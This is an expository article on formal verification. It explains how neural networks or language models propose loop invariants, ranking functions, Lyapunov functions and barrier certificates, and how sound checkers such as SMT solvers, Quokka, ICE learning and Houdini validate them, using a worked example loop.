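# Learned proposers and sound checkers: machine-guessed loop invariants, ranking functions, Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

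## Loops, dynamical systems and the certificates that prove things about them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, or a physical system under computer control, behaves as intended in every possible run. Such a proof often rests on a single *certificate*, a formula or function with a few properties that together imply the claim. For example, a loop invariant can certify that a program's loop behaves correctly, and a Lyapunov function can certify that an aircraft's autopilot is stable. Finding certificates has traditionally taken human insight or elaborate search, but researchers now also use neural networks and language models to guess them. The model that guesses, called the *proposer*, need not be reliable, because a separate, trusted program called the *checker* accepts or refutes each guess.

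### Why testing runs out

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs of inputs, so at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

The multiplier at least has a finite number of cases. A loop need not. Take a small program that Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, use as their running example:

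```
x = 0; y = 100
while y > 0:
    x = x + 3
    y = y - 5
```

The claim is that x > y when the loop ends. As written, the program has only one possible run, which makes 20 passes and stops with x = 60 and y = 0, so running it once is enough to check the claim. If y instead starts at a positive whole number n that the user types in, there are infinitely many possible runs, and the number of passes (n/5, rounded up) has no upper limit. Any finite number of tests leaves infinitely many values of n untried. A proof therefore has to cover every pass at once, and the only pattern of reasoning Dijkstra knew of that could handle loops was mathematical induction.

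### The while rule

The idea of attaching conditions to points in a program is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces it to a 1949 talk in Cambridge, where Alan Turing proposed that the programmer write down definite assertions that someone else can check one by one. Robert Floyd turned the idea into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967. Two years later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* gave rules for ordinary program text.

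Hoare's notation, in its modern form, is {P} S {Q}: if condition P is true before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For a loop "while B do S", where B is the loop guard and S the body, the rule asks for a condition I that meets three requirements:

- entry: P implies I;
- preservation: {I and B} S {I}, that is, if I and the guard are true before a pass, I is true after it;
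- exit: I together with "not B" implies Q.

If all three hold, then so does {P} while B do S {Q}. Hoare's own rule for loops contained only preservation. Entry and exit come from a companion rule that lets one strengthen a precondition and weaken a postcondition. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) states the combined version, which is the form that matters for machine-guessed invariants.

The justification is a short induction. I is true when execution first reaches the head of the loop, and each pass preserves it, so it is still true at the last arrival, when the guard is false. Each requirement is a *proof obligation*, a logical statement that must hold for the certificate to be valid. None of them refers to the number of passes, so three finite statements can cover infinitely many runs.

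For the program above, the condition 5x + 3y = 300 meets all three, and the check takes a few lines of school algebra.

Entry: with x = 0 and y = 100, 5·0 + 3·100 = 300.

Each pass through the loop preserves the invariant 5x + 3y = 300. A pass turns x into x + 3 and y into y − 5, so the left side becomes 5(x + 3) + 3(y − 5) = 5x + 15 + 3y − 15 = 5x + 3y, which is still 300 if it was 300 before the pass.

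The loop exits only when y ≤ 0. Then 5x = 300 − 3y ≥ 300, so x ≥ 60 and x > 0 ≥ y.

If the starting value is n instead of 100, the condition becomes 5x + 3y = 3n, and the same three steps work for every positive n.

This argument treats x and y as mathematical integers, which can grow without limit, but machine integers have a limited range. Hoare listed three things a computer might do when a result is too large: stop, use the largest number it can represent, or wrap around to the beginning. Evaluating the invariant can cause an overflow even when running the program does not. With 32-bit integers and n at two billion, for example, x and y stay in range throughout, but 3n does not. Hoare dealt with overflow by making the machine's overflow behaviour an explicit precondition of the proof.

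The condition "and S finishes" also means that a proof can be valid for a loop that never ends. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, keeping a remainder r and a quotient q, with the invariant x = r + y·q. When y is zero, the loop subtracts zero forever, but the proof is still valid because it covers only runs that end. This is called *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* also requires that every run ends. Apt and Olderog show that proving it for the division program requires an assumption that y > 0, a stronger invariant, and the observation that r shrinks on every pass but never drops below zero.

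### True, inductive, and strong enough

An *invariant* is a condition that is true every time execution reaches the loop head. An *inductive invariant* is one that satisfies entry and preservation. Not every invariant is inductive, and this causes much of the difficulty of the subject. Preservation has to hold for every state that satisfies the condition and the guard, including states the program never visits, because the condition is the only information about earlier execution that the proof can use.

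Here are four conditions for the running program. Every one of them is true at each of the 21 arrivals at the loop head.

| Condition | Entry | Preservation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x + 3y = 300 | holds | holds | holds |
| x ≥ 0 | holds | holds | fails at x = 0, y = 0 |
| y ≥ 0 | holds | fails at y = 3 | fails at x = 0, y = 0 |
| y > 0 or x > y | holds | fails at x = −10, y = 3 | holds |

The condition x ≥ 0 is inductive but too weak, because it does not rule out the loop ending with both variables at zero. The condition y ≥ 0 is not inductive, because a pass from y = 3 leads to y = −2. In the real program y is always a multiple of 5, but y ≥ 0 does not include that restriction. The last row more or less restates the claim, so it proves the claim at the exit, but it is not inductive either. From x = −10 and y = 3, one pass gives x = −7 and y = −2.

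Two of the failed conditions pass all three checks when combined into "x ≥ 0, and either y > 0 or x > y". If x is at least 0 at the start of a pass through the loop, it is at least 3 at the end, so x must be larger than y once y has dropped to zero or below. This certificate does not depend on the starting value 100. A true claim usually has many certificates, some much more elegant than others. Pinto and colleagues report that for this same program UAutomizer, a leading verifier that uses no machine learning, produced a 603-character invariant with 21 separate cases.

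Repairing a condition by adding another to it is called strengthening, and the conditions cannot always be proved one at a time. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives a loop in which x and y both start at 1 and each pass replaces both with their sum. Proving y ≥ 1 requires knowing that x is not negative, since x = −1 and y = 1 would lead to y = 0. Proving x ≥ 0 in turn requires knowing something about y. The two conditions are therefore inductive only when taken together.

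A correct invariant is therefore easy to guess. The condition "true" is an inductive invariant of every loop, but it proves nothing of interest. Wei and colleagues give the example of a program whose final claim is x ≠ 700. The invariant x > 0 is correct but doesn't help prove this claim. The invariant that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 proves it, because 700 is divisible by 7.

### The same idea for termination, stability and safety

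A *ranking function* proves that a loop ends. It is a quantity that decreases with every pass and cannot decrease forever. In the running example, y is a ranking function, since each pass lowers it by 5 and the loop continues only while it is positive. Turing had this idea in 1949 too, and asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops.

The other two certificates concern dynamical systems, in which a state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, changes over time according to a fixed law. A *Lyapunov function* proves stability. It behaves like energy: it is lowest at the resting point and decreases along every trajectory, so the system must settle there. A *barrier certificate* proves safety. Its zero level separates the states where the system may start from the states it must never enter, and the law of motion never carries the system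 across that level.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) treats invariants, ranking functions and Lyapunov functions as instances of one scheme. A proof rule lists requirements on a function of the system's state, and any function that meets them proves the property, wherever it came from. Turing and Hoare's requirements for programmers have the same logical form as a control engineer's requirements for an energy function. Control engineers have mostly built Lyapunov functions by hand, from the physics of the system.

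### How a solver checks an obligation

The check above was easy to do by hand, but doing thousands that way would be tedious. An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* is a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a formula true. Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that, unlike a general theorem prover, an SMT solver holds symbols such as + and < to their usual meaning.

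To verify that p implies q, one looks for a violation: values that make p true and q false. For preservation in the running program, with x′ and y′ for the values after a pass, the query is

5x + 3y = 300, y > 0, x′ = x + 3, y′ = y − 5, and 5x′ + 3y′ ≠ 300.

SMT-LIB (2026), the common input language for these solvers, defines three possible answers. *Unsat* means that no values satisfy the query, so the obligation holds for all of the infinitely many integers. *Sat* means that the solver has found values that satisfy it. If y ≥ 0 replaces the equation, the answer is sat, with y = 3 as one possible *counterexample*. *Unknown* means that the search was inconclusive, in which case a careful checker does not accept the certificate.

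A counterexample to entry is a real starting state at which the candidate is false, but a counterexample to preservation may be a state that the program can never reach, such as y = 3. In that case, the candidate needs strengthening and the program may be correct.

A checker is *sound* if whatever it accepts is true, and *complete* if it eventually accepts whatever is true. An answer of *unknown* compromises completeness but not soundness. *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation of the widely used solver cvc5, gives two reasons for this answer: the solver ran out of time or some other resource, or its methods do not cover that class of formulas. The running program needs only integer arithmetic without multiplication, since 5x is just x added to itself five times. Barrett and colleagues note that this arithmetic is decidable, so a solver with enough time and memory will always reach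 a verdict. The invariant of Hoare's division program, however, contains y·q, a product of two variables, and no algorithm decides all such formulas over the integers.

An unsat answer is also only as reliable as the solver, which is large and intricate software. Some solvers, such as cvc5, can output a proof of the answer for another program to check. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, always requires a checkable proof. People, search procedures or language models can construct the proof in any way, but it must end up as a chain of elementary steps in a fixed logic, and a small component called the *kernel* checks every step. A bug elsewhere in the system therefore cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof. Users have to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. A person still has to check the statement, because the kernel cannot determine whether it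 describes the program that is actually run.

### Finding is hard, checking is often routine

In principle, a suitable invariant exists for every true claim about a loop. Stephen Cook proved a theorem to this effect. Apt and Olderog explain that it requires a rich enough language for writing conditions and a prover who may use any true statement in that language. In a later, simpler proof, the invariant is the set of all states from which the loop, if it ends, ends with the claim true. In the running example, if k is the number of passes still to come, this set contains exactly the states where x + 3k > y − 5k. But writing this invariant down requires knowing in advance where the loop will end up, which is what the invariant was meant to help prove.

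No algorithm can get around this in general. In a language that rich, an algorithm that could always decide whether a suitable invariant exists could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a bad state, which is a form of Turing's halting problem. Restricting the shape of the invariant does not necessarily help. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017) shows that the question is undecidable even for invariants built only from linear inequalities, at least for programs with nonlinear arithmetic. The purely linear case was still open at the time.

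By contrast, for programs like the running example, checking a given candidate takes three solver queries in a decidable logic. But *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) shows that checking whether a candidate is inductive can be undecidable when it has the form "for every … there exists …", even for programs whose individual steps are simple to describe.

Where checking is decidable, though, a program can search for a certificate without any insight into the problem, by listing all candidates of a given shape and checking each in turn until one passes. If a certificate of that shape exists, the search will eventually find it, but this may take impractically long. If none exists, the search will run forever. A learned proposer is meant to reach good candidates sooner.

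## Why a bad guess cannot make a sound checker accept a false claim

Neural networks and language models often guess wrong, and no one can inspect a model and establish that its next guess will be right. A proof that rests on such a guess can still be reliable, because of a short theorem with three premises:

- sound checker: if the checker accepts a candidate, all of that candidate's proof obligations are true;
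- valid proof rule: if the obligations are all true for some candidate, the claim is true of the program;
- fixed statement: the user settles the program and the claim before the proposer acts, and nothing in the proposer's output can alter them.

If the checker accepts even one candidate, the claim is true of the program. Because the checker is sound, the accepted candidate's obligations are true, and because the proof rule is valid, those obligations imply the claim. Because the statement is fixed, this is the claim the user asked about.

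The proof holds whether the candidate came from a careful engineer, a random number generator or a model trained to deceive. It also holds for any number of attempts. Repeating a statistical test often enough will eventually produce a false positive by chance, but a sound checker rejects every certificate for a false claim, however many are tried. If the checker has a bug, though, each extra guess is another chance to trigger it.

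The induction behind the while rule shows that the proof rule for loops is valid. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates have different rules, which need their own proofs, but the rest of the argument is the same.

A checker that looks at only part of a run is not sound. If it examined only the first ten passes of the example loop, it would accept y ≥ 50 as an invariant, although y drops to 45 on the eleventh. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) sends a language model's invariants to ESBMC, a C verifier that can unroll a loop a limited number of times. For these checks, the system uses ESBMC only in a mode based on *k-induction*, a form of induction that covers every pass.

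A guess can accidentally change the statement being checked, which is supposed to stay fixed. In C, a double equals sign compares two values, but a single one assigns a value to a variable. Suppose the claim about the running program is x > 500, which is false because x ends at 60, and the proposer outputs the condition "x = 1000". Pasted into the program at the loop head, this sets x to 1000 on every arrival. The condition always passes because C treats any nonzero value as true, and the loop ends with x above 500. A sound checker would accept the claim because it is true of the changed program. Wei and colleagues therefore reject any candidate that contains an assignment, or an operator such as ++ that changes a variable, before they run the verifier.

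### Three worthless guesses

For the running program, three guesses that take no thought at all are "false", "true" and the claim itself, x > y.

Preservation and exit both hold for the condition "false", because they only apply to states that satisfy the condition, and no state does. Entry fails, because it requires the program's starting state, x = 0 and y = 100, to satisfy the condition.

The condition "true" passes the entry and preservation checks. It fails the exit check because y ≤ 0 alone does not imply x > y. For example, x = 0, y = 0 satisfies the first inequality but not the second.

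The claim x > y trivially passes the exit check. It also passes the preservation check, since each iteration raises x and lowers y. But it fails the entry check, because x starts at 0 and y starts at 100.

The entry check is the base case of the induction. Without it, a checker given the guess "false" would accept any claim, including that x ends at a million or that 0 = 1, because preservation and exit hold for "false" whatever the loop does and whatever the claim is.

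"False" passes all three checks only when the user's assumptions about the input contradict each other, for example n > 0 and n < 0. The program then has no permitted starting state, so the entry check passes. The checker correctly accepts every claim about such a program, because there are no runs that could violate it. The theorem still holds, but the user learns nothing about the program. Pinto and colleagues exclude both "true" and "false" from the invariants they use to train language models.

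### Quokka's two queries

Quokka, the system that Wei and colleagues built, does not check the three obligations one by one. It relies on a complete program verifier, usually UAutomizer, which takes a program and a property and answers *true*, *false* or *unknown*. The language model proposes a condition q for the head of a loop, and Quokka asks the verifier two questions:

- the invariant query: is q true every time execution reaches that point?
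- the target query: is the user's claim true if the verifier may assume q at that point?

The invariant query inserts an *assert* statement into the program, which reports an error if q is false. The target query inserts an *assume* statement instead, which silently stops the run if q is false. Neither query needs the other's answer, so Quokka runs them in parallel and combines the results as follows:

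| Invariant query | Target query | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| any answer | false | false |
| every other combination | | unknown |

Wei and colleagues prove that if the verifier is right whenever it answers true or false, then so is Quokka. They call this theorem Decision Soundness.

If the verdict is *true*, both queries returned true. Because the verifier is sound, q is true at every arrival in every run of the original program, so the assume statement never stops a run. The program with the assumption therefore has the same runs as the original. The target query established the claim for all of those runs, so the claim is true of the original program.

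If the verdict is *false*, the target query returned false, so some run of the program with the assumption violates the claim. An assume statement can only stop runs, not add them or change the value of a variable. The violating run therefore satisfied q at every arrival, and the original program can execute it too, so the claim is false of the original program. This argument doesn't depend on the invariant query's answer, so that answer makes no difference in the second row of the table.

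An example shows why the two verdicts need different evidence. The user enters any positive whole number n as the starting value of y, and the model guesses y ≤ 50, which is wrong whenever n is greater than 50.

Suppose the claim is x > 100. With n = 5, the loop makes one pass and x ends at 3. That run satisfies y ≤ 50 throughout, so the target query can find it. The verdict *false* is then correct even though the guess was wrong.

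Suppose the claim is x ≤ 100. The assumption stops every run that starts with y above 50, and the remaining runs make at most ten passes, so x is never more than 30. The target query can therefore return true and miss a bug, since the real program ends with x = 600 when n = 1,000. The invariant query prevents a false verdict. It cannot return true, because y ≤ 50 is not an invariant, so the verdict is *unknown*. If the target query does find a violation under a wrong assumption, the bug is still real, because the assumption only removes runs.

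The guess "false" is the extreme case. Assuming it stops every run at the loop head, so the target query would return true for any claim about the end of the program, and only the invariant query can prevent a false claim from being accepted. The guess "true" leads to a different result than it did under the while rule. It passes the invariant query immediately, and the target query is then the original problem. If UAutomizer can solve that problem alone, the verdict is *true* without any help from the model.

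Unlike the while rule, the invariant query also does not require q to be inductive. In the original program, for example, y ≥ 0 is true but not inductive, and UAutomizer may still prove it by finding a stronger, inductive invariant itself.

### What the proposer still controls

The theorem protects the user from false proofs, but a bad proposer can still waste the user's time. The solver takes time to check each candidate, and even a good one may use up the whole time limit. Wei and colleagues describe a loop in which two counters, c and y, start at zero and rise by one on each pass. The loop also adds up fifth powers of y. The model proposed c = y, which takes one line to prove by hand, but UAutomizer ran out of time on it.

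The proposer affects which true claims get proved. One that always proposed "true" as the invariant would never cause an error, but it would prove almost nothing under the while rule. A rejection or an *unknown* is therefore not evidence that a claim is false. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote checkers for several solvers' answers, and likewise notes that rejecting a correct certificate reduces the number of claims the system can prove but does not make it unsound.

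A certificate's readability does not affect whether the checker accepts it. For the running program, the checker accepts both UAutomizer's 603-character invariant and the equation 5x + 3y = 300. Pinto and colleagues used a language model to turn the long invariant into the equation, which also doubled the speed of verification.

### Earlier pairings of untrusted search and trusted checking

This division of labour is much older than language models. In the 1990s, John Harrison and Laurent Théry connected HOL, a proof assistant, to Maple, a computer algebra system. Maple was fast and easy to use but made logical errors. For example, Harrison (1994), in *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems*, reports that Maple evaluated the integral of √(x²) from −1 to 1 as 0. The correct answer is 1, because √(x²) is the absolute value of x.

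Harrison listed three ways for HOL to use an answer from Maple: trust it completely, trust it partly and attach a label to the resulting theorem, or check it. The worked example of checking is the integral of sin³u from 0 to t. Maple's answer was

−⅓ sin²t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔.

One can check an integral by differentiating it, which is much easier than integrating. HOL differentiated Maple's integral, but the result did not simplify to sin³t. Harrison then wrote x for sin t and y for cos t, and asked Maple to factorise the difference between the derivative and x³. Maple returned −⅔x(y² + x² − 1). HOL could confirm this factorisation by multiplying it out, and the bracket is zero because sin²t + cos²t = 1. Maple's integral was therefore correct, and HOL's proof of it did not depend on trusting either of Maple's answers.

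Harrison and Théry (1998), in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, made this separation of search from checking systematic. They related it to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find.

Later proof assistants use the same design. In *Deciding Univariate Polynomial Problems Using Untrusted Certificates in Isabelle/HOL* (2015), external programs find the roots of polynomials, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks them. This lets users switch to a different external solver without changing any formal proofs. For the same reason, developers can replace the language model in a verification system with a newer one and keep the system's guarantee.

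A checker is most useful if it is simpler than the things it checks. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) recalls J Moore's remark that for years the code of the theorem prover NQTHM was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. Pollack proposed letting elaborate tools find a proof and write out every step, then rechecking the steps with a program small enough for a person to read and understand.

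### What remains in the trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it appears to mean. It has four parts, and the proposer is not one of them.

- The solver. A wrong *unsat* turns a false obligation into an accepted one, and Philipp notes that researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in the widely used solver z3. Philipp's system has a modified z3 write a proof with each such answer, which a separate, formally verified checker must accept. It certified all 3,726 queries that Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, generated from 20 packages of code. Trust then shifts to smaller components, such as the kernel of a proof assistant, and to the compilers and the programs that read the input files.

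- The generator of obligations. This is the program that translates source code and a candidate into solver queries. An *unsat* answer shows that a query has no solution, but does not show that it was the right query. If the generator left out the entry obligation, "false" would prove everything. Philipp's system checks the last stage of Verus's translation each time it runs, but still trusts the earlier stages.

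- The statement. Philipp's system freezes each specification after review, and a software guard refuses attempts by the AI agents to edit it. Freezing prevents tampering, but it preserves any mistake that the reviewers missed. According to Pollack, a person who checks what a theorem means can skip the proof, but must read the statement, the assumptions and every definition that the statement uses.

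- The match between the model and the real system. A proof that treats integers as unlimited may not apply to a machine whose integers overflow. The gap is usually wider for physical systems. Abate points out that engineers may know a model's parameters only imprecisely, and may know some components only through their inputs and outputs. A Lyapunov function can prove that an autopilot's equations are stable while the real aircraft oscillates, because the equations leave out a delay in its sensors.

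## Refining guesses with counterexamples

When a check fails, the solver usually returns a counterexample, which rules out other guesses too. In the running program, x ≥ 0 fails the exit check at (x, y) = (0, 0), because the guard and the claim x > y are both false there. Every other condition that is true at (0, 0) fails for the same reason, including "true", y ≥ 0 and x ≤ 60. A proposer that stores this state can skip all of them without calling the solver.

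In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), the proposer guesses a candidate consistent with every counterexample so far, and the checker either accepts it or returns a new counterexample for the next guess. "Inductive" here means generalising from examples, not mathematical induction.

### From program sketches to invariants

CEGIS began as a way to write programs. In 2006, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, presented a language in which the programmer leaves out the hard parts of a fast program and supplies a simple, slow program as its specification. One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word and returns a word with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. The unfinished program, or *sketch*, is

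~(x + ??) & (x + ??)

Here ~ flips every bit, & keeps only the bits that are 1 in both words, and each ?? is an unknown constant. The task is to find constants c such that, for all inputs x, the sketch S(x, c) gives the same output as the specification P(x). Solving for c and x together is difficult, so the system divides the work between two solvers:

1. Choose a random input and put it in a set.
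2. The first solver looks for constants that give the right output on every input in the set. If there are none, no completion of the sketch is correct.
3. The second solver looks for an input on which those constants give a wrong output. If there is none, the constants are correct.
4. Otherwise, add that input to the set and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first input is 0, for which the right output is 1. The constants 2 and 1 work, since ~2 & 1 = 1. But on the input 1 they give ~3 & 2 = 0 instead of the correct 2. With both inputs in the set, the first solver has to try different constants, such as 0 and 1. The second solver finds no input on which these fail.

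The loop must stop, because each round adds a new input and there are finitely many inputs. In practice it stops much earlier: a sketch for reversing the bits of a 64-bit word took only 59 rounds, although such a word has 2^64 possible values. The number of rounds in these experiments grew roughly with the number of unknown bits in the sketch, not with the number of possible inputs. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* later used the name CEGIS for a more general version of the loop that handles concurrent programs.

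This method can find a loop invariant if the program is fixed and the invariant is the unknown. A candidate must then satisfy the three proof obligations for all states, rather than a specification for all inputs. Abate describes how the same method can find Lyapunov functions, with points in a continuous space as counterexamples.

In program synthesis, the specification gives the right output for every counterexample, but when the goal is an invariant, the checker may be unable to determine whether a given state belongs inside or outside it.

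### Why a failure of preservation needs two states

Counterexamples to two of the three obligations have a clear label. If entry fails, the solver finds a starting state that the candidate excludes. Every correct invariant must include that state, so it is a *positive* example. If exit fails, the solver finds a state that the candidate includes but where the loop would end with the claim false. Every correct invariant must exclude that state, so it is a *negative* example.

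If preservation fails, the solver finds a state s that satisfies the candidate and the guard, and a state t, one pass later, that does not satisfy the candidate. The proposer can repair the candidate by excluding s or including t. Both repairs may be possible, and the check does not determine which one leads to an invariant.

Garg, Löding and colleagues pointed out in *ICE* (2014) that when a guessed invariant includes a state s but not its successor t, many earlier systems chose to exclude s or include t without knowing which was right. A wrong choice can rule out the simplest invariants or keep the refinement loop running forever. They instead give the proposer the pair as an *implication*: if the invariant includes s, it must also include t. ICE stands for examples, counterexamples and implications, where "counterexamples" means negative examples.

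Formally, let P be a set of positive examples, N a set of negative examples and R a set of implications. The proposer must find a set of states H such that

- H contains every state in P;
- H contains no state in N;
- for every pair (s, t) in R, if s is in H, then t is in H.

With implications, the checker can always show what is wrong with a guess without ruling out a correct invariant. Garg and colleagues prove that positive and negative examples alone are not enough for this.

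Their example is a program that searches an array of 100 entries. The entry at position p is 1, where p is between 25 and 74, and the program sets j to 1 when it finds a 1. The variable i counts the entries searched so far. From a few test runs, a proposer might guess "if i > 50, then j = 1". This fits every positive and negative example from those runs, but it is not inductive. When p is 25, the state i = 50, j = 0 satisfies the guess, but the next state, i = 51, j = 0, does not. A checker that can send only labelled states has no basis for labelling either one, but a checker that can also send pairs of states can send this pair. With enough such pairs, the proposer arrives at the correct condition, "if i > p, then j = 1".

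### A complete run

The running example starts with x = 0 and y = 100, and each pass through the loop adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. Here is one possible run of ICE learning on it.

| Round | Guess | Failed check | Counterexample | Later guesses must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x > 0 | entry | (0, 100) | include (0, 100) |
| 2 | x ≥ 0 | exit | (0, 0) | exclude (0, 0) |
| 3 | x > 0 or y > 0 | preservation | (−3, 1) → (0, −4) | exclude (−3, 1) or include (0, −4) |
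| 4 | x ≥ 0 and (x > 0 or y > 0) | none | | |

The guess in round 3 includes (0, 100), excludes (0, 0), and passes the exit check, because if y ≤ 0 at the end, x must be positive and therefore greater than y. But the guess also allows x = −3, y = 1, and one pass of the loop turns that into x = 0, y = −4, where neither half of the guess is true.

The guess in round 4 repairs this by excluding (−3, 1), and it passes all three checks:

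- Entry: at (0, 100), x ≥ 0 and y > 0.
- Preservation: if x ≥ 0 before a pass, then x ≥ 3 after it, so x ≥ 0 and x > 0 are both true.
- Exit: if y ≤ 0, the second half of the condition requires x > 0, so x > y.

If the checker had labeled either state in round 3 instead of returning an implication, it would have ruled out a valid certificate. Marking (0, −4) as positive would have ruled out both the answer found in round 4 and the equation 5x + 3y = 300. Marking (−3, 1) as negative would have allowed those two but ruled out the certificate from Cook's theorem, which includes every state from which the loop ends with the claim true. The state (−3, 1) is one of these, because the loop ends from there at (0, −4), and 0 > −4.

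The proposer could also have kept (−3, 1) and included (0, −4), for example by guessing "y > 0 or x > y". That guess agrees with all the counterexamples so far, but fails preservation at (−10, 3) → (−7, −2). The claim is false at (−7, −2), so every later guess must exclude that state and, because of the implication, also (−10, 3).

The certificate from round 4 constrains x and y much less than the equation 5x + 3y = 300 does. For example, it includes (1, 1), which the equation excludes and the program never reaches. It also could not prove the stronger claim that x is at least 60, although the equation can. But it is enough to prove x > y, and CEGIS stops at the first candidate that passes.

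### Houdini: guess many conditions and discard the bad ones

A proposer can reach an invariant in steps. Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, start with a large pool of simple conditions and assume that all of them are true. Houdini deletes any condition that the checker finds can fail at entry or after a pass through the loop, and repeats this until the checker finds no more failures.

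Suppose the pool for the running program contains six conditions. Houdini needs four rounds:

| Condition | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x > y | deleted in round 1 | false at (0, 100) |
| x = 0 | deleted in round 2 | a pass changes x from 0 to 3 |
| y ≥ 0 | deleted in round 2 | (0, 3) → (3, −2) |
| x ≤ 3 | deleted in round 3 | (3, 5) → (6, 0) |
| x ≥ 0 | kept | |
| x > 0 or y > 0 | kept | |

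In round 1, no state satisfies x > y, x = 0 and the guard y > 0 together, so no condition can fail the preservation check, and only the entry check finds an error. In round 2, x ≤ 3 passes only because the checker still assumes x = 0, and once x = 0 is removed, x ≤ 3 fails too. In round 4, the two remaining conditions pass together and form the same certificate as before. The condition "x > 0 or y > 0" is not inductive alone, but x ≥ 0 excludes the states from which the loop body would violate it.

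Donaldson's *Invariant Generation Using Houdini* sketches a proof that Houdini returns the largest jointly inductive subset of the pool. The union of two inductive groups of conditions is also inductive, so there is a single largest inductive group. Houdini never deletes a member of that group, because as long as the whole group is in the pool, the checker assumes all of it before a pass, and this is enough to prove that each member holds afterward. Every unsuccessful round deletes at least one condition, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the size of the pool.

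This also means that if the surviving conditions are too weak to prove the claim, no other selection from the pool joined by "and" can be an inductive invariant that proves it. But Houdini only joins conditions with "and", so given x > 0 and y > 0 as separate candidates, it would never construct "x > 0 or y > 0". A larger pool is more likely to contain the conditions needed, but it takes more solver time.

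Flanagan and Leino generated their pool from simple patterns, such as comparing each integer field with other fields and with −1, 0 and 1. Their checker, ESC/Java, finds bugs in Java programs but is deliberately unsound. The inferred conditions reduced warnings from 1,250 to 545 on an 11,000-line email program, and from 252 to 41 on a 2,000-line program for sampling web-crawler records.

Contradictory guesses are harmless if the checker tests them all, but dangerous when they concern library code that the checker cannot examine. If Houdini guessed both that a library function returns a negative number and that it does not, nothing would refute either guess. ESC/Java would then treat the function as never returning and skip all the code after a call to it. Flanagan and Leino therefore allow only consistent guesses about libraries.

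Garg and colleagues classify Houdini as an ICE learner that does not use negative examples. It always proposes the strongest conjunction that fits the examples so far. If that conjunction includes a state s, then so does every other conjunction from the pool that fits the examples, so an implication from s to t can only be satisfied by including t.

### When the loop is certain to stop

If the proposer has finitely many candidates and only guesses ones consistent with every earlier counterexample, the guess-and-check loop must stop. Each counterexample refutes the guess that produced it, so the proposer never repeats a guess and eventually either finds a certificate or runs out of candidates.

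*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) notes that there is no such guarantee when there are infinitely many candidates. A proposer for the running program might start with "y > 0 or x > y" and exclude just one more state each time preservation fails. The checker could then return (−5, 3), (−6, 3), (−7, 3) and so on forever. Adding x ≥ 0 would exclude all of these at once, but no finite list of counterexamples forces the proposer to generalise this way.

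Garg and colleagues solve this problem by searching in stages. Their proposer builds formulas from inequalities such as x − y ≤ c, joined by "and" and "or". Each stage limits the shape of the formula and the size of the constants, which leaves finitely many possibilities. A solver looks for a formula that fits all the examples, and if none does, the next stage allows more complicated ones. If any formula of this kind is a suitable invariant, the search will find one, whichever counterexamples the checker returns. The tool found an invariant for every program they tested, taking at most 14.2 seconds per program.

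Counterexamples sometimes show that the claim is false. Suppose the claim were x > 500. The state (0, 100) is a positive example, and (60, 0) is a negative one, because the loop ends there with x = 60. Twenty implications, one for each pass, connect them. No set can include (0, 100), exclude (60, 0) and respect all twenty implications, so no invariant can prove the claim. The twenty passes also form a real run that violates it.

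The guarantees depend on each new guess being consistent with the earlier counterexamples, but a language model may repeat a guess even after it is given the error message. The loop can still be useful. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports that two language models working from verifier errors annotated 98.2% of 110 programs within eight repairs. A system can also test each new guess on the stored counterexamples before it calls the solver, since evaluating a formula at a few points takes almost no time.

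The loop can also stall if the solver returns *unknown*, because then there is no counterexample to learn from. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017) extends CEGIS to this case. The verification engine returns information about what it could not prove, and the proposer uses this to choose its next guess.

### How many queries it takes

Even a loop that is guaranteed to stop may need too many rounds to be practical. Jha and Seshia relate the number of rounds to the *teaching dimension*, a measure from learning theory of how many examples a perfectly helpful teacher would need, in the worst case, to single out one candidate from all the others. A CEGIS loop that has to find one particular target needs at least that many rounds in the worst case.

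The teaching dimension depends heavily on the candidates. For conditions of the form x ≥ c, with c a whole number, two examples are enough, one showing that c is inside and one showing that c − 1 is outside. If the candidates are instead "false" and the conditions x = 1, x = 2, and so on up to x = 1,000, the teacher needs 1,000 examples to single out "false", because each example rules out only one of the other candidates. Invariants are usually easier to teach in one respect, because several different certificates may prove the same claim.

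Jha and Seshia prove that finding a solution with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, even when there are finitely many candidates and examples. They also show that asking for the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one does not let CEGIS solve any more problems. It may still speed up the search.

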